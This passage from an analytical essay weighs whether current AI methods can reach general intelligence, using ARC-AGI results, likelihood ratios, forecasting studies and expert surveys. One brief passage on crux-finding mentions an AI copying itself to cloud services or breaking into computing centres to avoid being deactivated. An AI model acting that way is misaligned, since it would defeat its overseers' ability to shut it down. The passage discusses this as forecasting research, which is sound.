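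The third prediction is the most useful because it concerns a result that supporters of scaling expect and Bakshi does not. One of its example tests, a set of mathematics problems called MATH, is already too easy to show further gains by leading models, but Bakshi allows researchers to substitute harder tests. Results could prove any of the five predictions wrong, but none has an end date after which it would be judged correct.

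Bakshi's main example was out of date when it appeared. He cites ARC-AGI-2, where the best contest entry in 2025 scored 24%, as proof that success on one test disappears on its successor. By the time he published, general models had reached about 90% on ARC-AGI-2. Scores fell again on version 3, but only for about five months.

### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* in 2026 that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Johnson's summary, they point out that no person knows everything or can do every job, so nobody should demand this of a machine. They also argue that intelligence doesn't require a human kind of brain, independence or profitable work.

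They then rank the evidence in three tiers. The lowest includes ordinary conversation, the middle includes olympiad medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the highest includes revolutionary discoveries. They argue that leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that we ask no more than this of people. The models' mathematical results in the autumn have since arguably met part of the third. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also described GPT-6 Astra as AGI, which Marcus disputed.

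LeCun's answer to such claims is that we still have no household robots and no cars that learn to drive themselves as quickly as a teenager does. Chen and colleagues answer objections about bodies by pointing out that Stephen Hawking could barely move, yet nobody doubted his intelligence. But this doesn't fully answer LeCun. Hawking couldn't have made coffee in a strange kitchen, but he could have told someone else how. A driverless car has working wheels, brakes and cameras, so if it fails to cope with an unfamiliar road, the fault is in its judgement.

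Chen and colleagues could fairly answer that a teenager has spent about 17 years learning how objects move before the first driving lesson. They are also right that we shouldn't set a higher standard for machines than for people. By the human standard, though, general intelligence includes the ability to learn an ordinary job, and none of the six models in Epoch AI's November study met the employee standard on any task. The claim is reasonable if general intelligence means broad competence at intellectual questions, but premature if it means being able to take on most intellectual work, including work one wasn't prepared for.

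### Moving the goalposts

Optimists complain that when a machine passes a test, sceptics decide that the test never measured intelligence and propose a harder one. Soon after ARC-AGI-3 launched, a participant in the forum thread predicted that models would score well on it, enthusiasts would announce AGI, cynics would scoff, and Chollet would release version 4. Models did score well within months, and Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release version 4 in early 2027.

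Sceptics reply that a pass can reveal a flaw in the test, as Deep Blue's victory did. This is another case of the Duhem problem, since a surprising pass may mean either that the machine has the ability or that the test didn't require it. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) takes the second view of ARC's version 2. Sceptics must sometimes be right to revise a test, but if they may do so after every pass, no result can count against their position.

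A simple rule can separate fair revisions from excuses. Someone who rejects a pass should name an ability that the test missed, and show that the system that passed fails at a task that requires this ability but that ordinary people can do. If they can't produce such a task, the pass should stand. They should also say in advance what they will concede if a later system succeeds at the task.

The objection to chess as a test of general intelligence is clearly justified, because Deep Blue couldn't even play noughts and crosses. The first two revisions of ARC-AGI were also justified. After o3 did well on version 1, it scored 3% on version 2, which people could solve, and leading models later scored under 1% on version 3. In December 2024 Chollet gave a condition for ending the revisions, writing that AGI will have arrived when nobody can think up tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard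 for AI.

Version 4 may be harder to defend. According to Faisal, it will test the "invention gap", the ability to create new ideas instead of applying known ones. It will be as fair as earlier versions if ordinary people can do its tasks and leading models can't. But if it requires inventions that most people could never make, failing won't show that a machine lacks general intelligence, because most people would fail too.

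AI took five years to pass 85% on version 1 of the test, at most 15 months on version 2 and just over five months on version 3, counting the adapted setup. Sceptics found a real gap each time, but each gap closed sooner than the last. Even if the revisions were fair, anyone who expected current approaches to stall at one of these gaps should now be less confident that they will stall at the next.

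The rule applies to optimists as well. Dropping physical skills from definitions of AGI, as Mitchell described, made the definitions easier to meet. Anyone who announces AGI after a perfect score on puzzle games should say beforehand which failures would make them withdraw the claim. Sceptics can currently find such failures without a new puzzle, in the research tasks that Epoch AI's staff do every week and in physical tasks in an unfamiliar kitchen.

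## Evidence that would separate the rival views

Results that one side expects much more than the other would help separate the two views. New benchmark records settle little because both sides expect AI systems to keep setting them.

### Likelihood ratios

The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how much more probable it is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Someone who expresses her confidence as odds can update it by multiplying:

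new odds = old odds × P(evidence | sufficient) / P(evidence | insufficient).

Suppose someone starts with even odds that current AI approaches are sufficient for general intelligence, and the best models then reach the top score on a well-known benchmark. Developers work hard on such benchmarks whether or not their methods lead to general intelligence, so she gives this result a probability of 0.95 if current approaches are sufficient and 0.8 if they are not. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.19, which raises her confidence that current approaches are sufficient from 50% to 54%.

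Ten such results should raise her confidence only a little more than one does, because they are not independent. The same models, training methods and incentives produce all ten, so once models have mastered one benchmark, she should expect them to master the next. If each later result has a probability of 0.99 on one hypothesis and 0.97 on the other, all ten together raise her confidence only to about 59%. If the results were independent, multiplying the ten ratios together would give about 5.6 and raise her confidence to 85%.

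Now suppose the test is whether an AI system learns a new profession on the job by a date both sides set in advance. She gives this a probability of 0.5 if current approaches are sufficient, since it might take longer even then, and 0.05 if they are not. The likelihood ratio is 10, so a success would raise her confidence that current approaches are sufficient from 50% to 91%. If the date passes without a success, the ratio is 0.5/0.95 and her confidence falls to about 34%.

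The same evidence can also bring people who start with different estimates closer together. A success would move a sceptic from 10% to 53% and an optimist from 90% to 99%, cutting the gap from 80 percentage points to 46. A failure would leave them at about 6% and 83%, almost as far apart as before.

Christiano's promise to Yudkowsky about the mathematics olympiad followed this rule. One bit of credit is a likelihood ratio of 2, and doubling the odds raises a probability from 25% to 40%, the figure he had named.

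Both sides need to write down their probabilities before the result arrives. If the sceptic decides afterwards that success had a probability of 0.4, the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 1.25 and she barely has to change her mind.

### Where the predictions differ

Sarma and colleagues name three abilities to watch as developers train much larger models: reasoning about problems unlike the training data, working out causes, and solving problems that take many steps over a long time. If models become robust at these, that would significantly support the view that current approaches are sufficient, whereas continued brittleness despite massive increases in computation would significantly support the opposite view. Several more specific tests would help distinguish these outcomes.

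**Learning after training.** A new employee is usually much better at the job after three months. Supporters of current approaches expect models to improve in a similar way by keeping notes, using longer contexts and receiving routine updates. *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence*, an essay by a sceptic, treats how fast a system learns, and whether it keeps learning after training, as the real test of intelligence. Researchers could give a model and new hires the same unfamiliar job and compare their work in the first and twelfth weeks. They could choose the job at random after the model's release so that developers couldn't prepare for it. The two sides would have to agree beforehand whether a model that changes its own weights on the job is an incremental improvement or a new method.

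**Learning from little data.** Both sides accept that pretraining uses far more text than any person reads, but they disagree about how much data a model needs to learn a new skill after pretraining. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 favours the optimists, though those games take far less learning than a trade or a science does. DeepMind's AlphaStar is weaker evidence because it dates from 2019 and had no broad pretraining to build on. It learned the video game StarCraft II partly from 971,000 recorded human games, or about 18 years of continuous play if each lasted ten minutes.

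**Reliability over months.** In 2023 Patel asked Sutskever what the most likely reason would be if language models turned out to have little economic value. Sutskever thought this outcome improbable but named a lack of reliability, meaning that "you still have to look over the answers and double-check everything". Long projects require a very low rate of serious mistakes. A system that makes one on 1% of working days has only a 28% chance of getting through six months without any. To have a 90% chance, it could make one on only about one working day in 1,200. People make serious mistakes too, so a fair test would compare the system with good employees. Because both sides expect some improvement, this evidence is weaker than it looks.

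**Physical work.** A system built with current methods that could do housework in unfamiliar homes would count against LeCun's position. The lack of such a system would be much weaker evidence for his position, because many definitions of general intelligence leave out physical skills. Researchers also disagree about how hard the problem is. AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues that an agent can't learn how to act just by watching video, but that no intrinsic obstacle to robots with human-level performance has appeared so far.

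**New concepts.** The proof of the Riemann hypothesis answered a question a person asked in 1859. A stronger test is whether AI can come up with an idea that changes which questions people ask. Hassabis has proposed training a model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The answer is known, so no panel would have to judge whether the idea is important. But there is much less text from before 1912 to train on, and later knowledge could get into the training data through modern editions or wrongly dated documents. Success would be strong evidence, but failure would mean little, since almost no physicist of 1911 could have done it either.

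The most damaging result for supporters of current approaches would be a plateau, in which a series of much larger training runs brought little or no improvement on fresh tasks. One disappointing run could have many causes, so the evidence would be much stronger if several companies with different data got the same result. Benchmark scores might keep rising during such a plateau, which would be consistent with Sutskever's view.

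If a world model or a neuro-symbolic system outperformed a language model with the same computation, data and engineering effort, current approaches would no longer be the best available, though they could still be sufficient. The result would be evidence against their sufficiency mainly if the rival succeeded at tasks on which scaling up language models had stopped improving results.

Rough numbers show how unequal these tests are. The probabilities below are only illustrations, for someone who starts at 50% and waits until the end of 2030:

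| Evidence | Probability if sufficient | Probability if insufficient | Confidence if it happens | Confidence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI learns an unfamiliar profession on the job | 0.5 | 0.05 | 91% | 34% |
| AI learns new skills from as few examples as people | 0.4 | 0.1 | 80% | 40% |
| AI works for six months as reliably as a good employee | 0.7 | 0.3 | 70% | 30% |
| AI does housework in unfamiliar homes | 0.3 | 0.05 | 86% | 42% |
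| AI originates a major scientific concept | 0.25 | 0.05 | 83% | 44% |
| Several companies' models stall on fresh tasks despite far more computation | 0.05 | 0.4 | 11% | 61% |
| A rival method wins at equal cost | 0.2 | 0.4 | 33% | 57% |

With these numbers, four of the five achievements would each support sufficiency more strongly than their absence would count against it. For reliability, the two effects are equal. Supporters can nearly always say that a missing ability needs a few more years, but a plateau is harder to explain away. The rows also overlap, since a system that learned a profession would probably be reliable as well, so multiplying all the ratios together would count some evidence twice.

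### Triggers for revising plans

Governments and companies may have to act before any of these tests is complete. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise any assumption of slow progress if AI systems either independently complete software projects lasting several weeks or automate more than half of AI research. They advise against linking automatic responses to these developments. AI has already passed professional examinations and other thresholds that would once have seemed remarkable, and none of these alone changed policy much.

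Both triggers are better evidence about how fast AI will progress than about whether current approaches are sufficient for general intelligence. Automated research matters to the second question mainly because systems that fall short of general intelligence might still discover how to achieve it. A high share of automated research doesn't show that progress will become self-reinforcing, because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, more automation may be needed just to keep up the current pace.

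Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a threshold for when it would. His formula is

R = χa/σ,

where a is how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later AI research, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones later. If it is below 1, the effect fades. With a at 2 and σ at 1, for example, R is 0.8 if 40% of the gain gets through and 1.2 if 60% does.

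R resembles Fermi's k, the number of new neutrons each neutron produces, but nobody has yet tested Burtsev's model as Fermi's group tested theirs. In the model's simplest version, more money and more chips speed up research without changing R. Progress can therefore be rapid while R is below 1, and R can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. To find out whether R is above 1, researchers would have to measure a, χ and σ over several generations of models. Even an R above 1 would not show that current approaches are sufficient, because in Burtsev's model growing difficulty can later push R back below 1.

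### Attempts to find cruxes

A *crux* is a factual question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger question. The most careful searches for cruxes about AI have focused on how dangerous it is, not on whether current approaches are sufficient, but they show how hard good cruxes are to find.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 experts in the field who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were *superforecasters*, generalists with outstanding forecasting records. For eight weeks both groups read, debated and looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would shift their views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

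At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Several who changed their minds credited outside events, such as growing attention to the risks after the release of GPT-4, rather than the other side's arguments.

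The question expected to bring the groups closest together was whether ARC Evals, now called METR, would find certain dangerous abilities in AI systems by 2030. For the typical pair, the answer should reduce the disagreement by around 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Even this question was hard to define precisely. One reader asked whether an AI that could "avoid being deactivated" only had to copy itself to several cloud services or had to break into secure computing centres, which is far more difficult.

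Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned participants from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction. No event before 2030 was likely to refute either starting point. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that cruxes also fail because people break a problem down into different parts, so a question central to one person's reasoning may have no place in another's.

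The same essay discusses *mutual information* as a way to measure a crux. A person's uncertainty about a claim with probability p is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is greatest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. A question is worth the amount by which its answer reduces this uncertainty on average. In one of the Forecasting Research Institute's examples, a participant gives catastrophe a 25% chance and a possible event a 20% chance. She would move to 6.2% if the event happened and 29.7% if it didn't. Her uncertainty would fall on average from 0.562 to 0.533, or by 5%.

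By this measure, asking whether AI will learn a new profession removes about 21% of the uncertainty of someone who starts at 50%, while asking whether it will master another benchmark removes about 4%. Questions about sufficiency may therefore make better cruxes than questions about catastrophe, which also depends on AI systems' goals and governments' responses. But the 21% figure depends on both sides accepting the probabilities in the example, and nobody has run a similar collaboration to test this.

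In a separate study, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find better questions. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named plausible events that would change it. The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how much the answer to each would change their own forecasts. The questions with answers due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting sites. Still, the best question compared provided only about 6% of the information that knowing the final outcome would.

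Kurzweil's bet with Kapor about the two-hour Turing test scored 0.27%, and a question about machines matching human intelligence scored 0.14%. These low scores mean that the superforecasters expected to learn little about extinction from either question, but the questions may still be useful for judging whether current approaches are sufficient. The exact figures are not reliable, because only eight forecasters answered, often very quickly, and the questions were unusually hard.

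METR (2025) addressed the dispute over capabilities more directly in a pilot study with eight experts and ten superforecasters. It gave them hypothetical test results, such as AI matching top human researchers at AI research tasks by 2027, and asked how likely it was that progress would then speed up more than threefold. Participants therefore had to commit to an interpretation of the evidence before seeing it.

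The most useful crux about timelines probably comes from an informal comparison of the views of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. Lifland expects human-level AI far sooner than Erdil does. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that a crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark scores reflect real progress, not how fast they expect scores to rise. Comparing scores with performance at work could therefore settle their disagreement, but another year of record scores can't.

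### Surveys of experts

If the evidence is hard to interpret, it seems natural to ask AI researchers what they think. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents to an AAAI survey considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

The survey had 475 participants, of whom 67% were academics and 53% lived in North America. Participants chose which topics to answer questions about, and the AAAI warns that the roughly one third who answered on robotics were self-selected. The same applies to those who answered the question about AGI. The survey was part of a project that ended in spring 2025, before most of the gains from reinforcement learning and long reasoning, and people could reasonably disagree about whether "scaling up current approaches" included those methods.

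How much the 76% should count depends on how often researchers are this sceptical about methods that later work. Suppose the probability of such scepticism is 0.4 if current approaches are sufficient and 0.7 if they are not. The survey would then lower someone's confidence that current approaches are sufficient from 50% to about 36%. A single case of an AI system learning a new profession would outweigh that drop.

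AI Impacts runs the largest survey of when researchers who have published at leading AI conferences expect machines to outperform people at every task. In 2022 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060. A year later the date was 2047, 13 years earlier. ChatGPT appeared between the two rounds, so researchers may have been responding to new evidence. Some of the change could also come from a different mix of respondents, because AI Impacts recruited from twice as many conferences in 2023. Either way, a forecast that can move this far in a year is not a stable measure of how distant the goal is.

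Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in July 2025 that results from a 2024 round should be out soon. She was replying to a question AlexChalk asked in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024* (2025). In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 round as the most recent large survey.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is more up to date. It regularly surveys the same group of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results from April and May 2026. To count as AGI in this survey, a system had to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than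 five times the cost of human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047. These dates are much later than Amodei's or Hassabis's, but the definition is also unusually strict. The dates don't show whether the experts expect current approaches to lead to AGI, because someone who expects AGI in 2050 could be counting on either more scaling or a new idea.

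The question also asks panellists to predict what their colleagues will believe. An earlier LEAP question of this kind asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been "rapid". The Forecasting Research Institute, which wrote the question, first reported the average answer of 23% as a 23% chance of rapid progress. This was a mistake because someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" may think there is no chance that most of it will. Readers pointed out the error, and the institute's *Introducing LEAP* now carries a correction.

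### How accurate forecasters have been

Nobody has a track record at predicting AGI, because it has not arrived, and older predictions give little reason for confidence. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 of them, which found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from non-experts' and from past forecasts that had failed. Forecasters tended to place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they made the prediction.

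Forecasters have a track record on smaller questions, and for several years they underestimated progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of benchmark scores. For a set of competition mathematics problems, the median forecast for June 2022 was about 13%, but the best model scored 50%. Sarma and colleagues report that machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, while superforecasters still guessed too low.

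A larger tournament in 2022 had a similar result. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI did reach that level, which favours the experts by a ratio of almost 4, although both groups had thought it very unlikely.

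Forecasts for 2025 were much better. At the end of 2024 and in early 2025, 421 people predicted how AI would do over the year. They were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
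| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters overestimated only the SWE-bench Verified score, which flawed tasks may have held down. They underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. The revenue result counts against the idea that AI is improving only on tests, since customers were paying for it. But people also pay for useful tools that are far from general intelligence.

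Accurate benchmark forecasts don't necessarily mean that the same people are right about human-level AI by 2030, although AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that they might naively suggest it. In Epoch AI's analysis, forecasters who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as those who expected it sooner. They did slightly better, but the difference could be chance. The likelihood ratio between the two groups was therefore close to 1.

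Scenario writers have also revised their views in both directions. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his forecast for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. A few months later, Cotra decided that she had been too cautious.

In 2026, progress was again faster than many forecasts. In the spring, LEAP's experts predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

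There was a bigger surprise in mathematics. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts whether AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. The median answer was 60%, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about 14 months after the survey.

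If an expert thought the chance was the same every year, a forecast of 60% by 2040 implied only about a 7% chance of a proof by November 2026. A forecast of 81% implied about 12%, and a forecast of 30% implied about 3%. The early proof therefore favours the boldest quarter of the panel over the most cautious quarter by roughly 4 to 1, at least on mathematics.

This record is a good reason to distrust experts who say that AI will take decades to pass a particular test. It is a weaker reason to reject the AAAI respondents' doubts that current approaches are sufficient, because nearly all the scored forecasts concern benchmarks, mathematics and revenue. Most questions from the 2022 tournament and the adversarial collaboration will resolve in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use them to check whether forecasters who are accurate over one or two years are also accurate over five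 to eight, and whether the most accurate forecasters hold different views about the long run.
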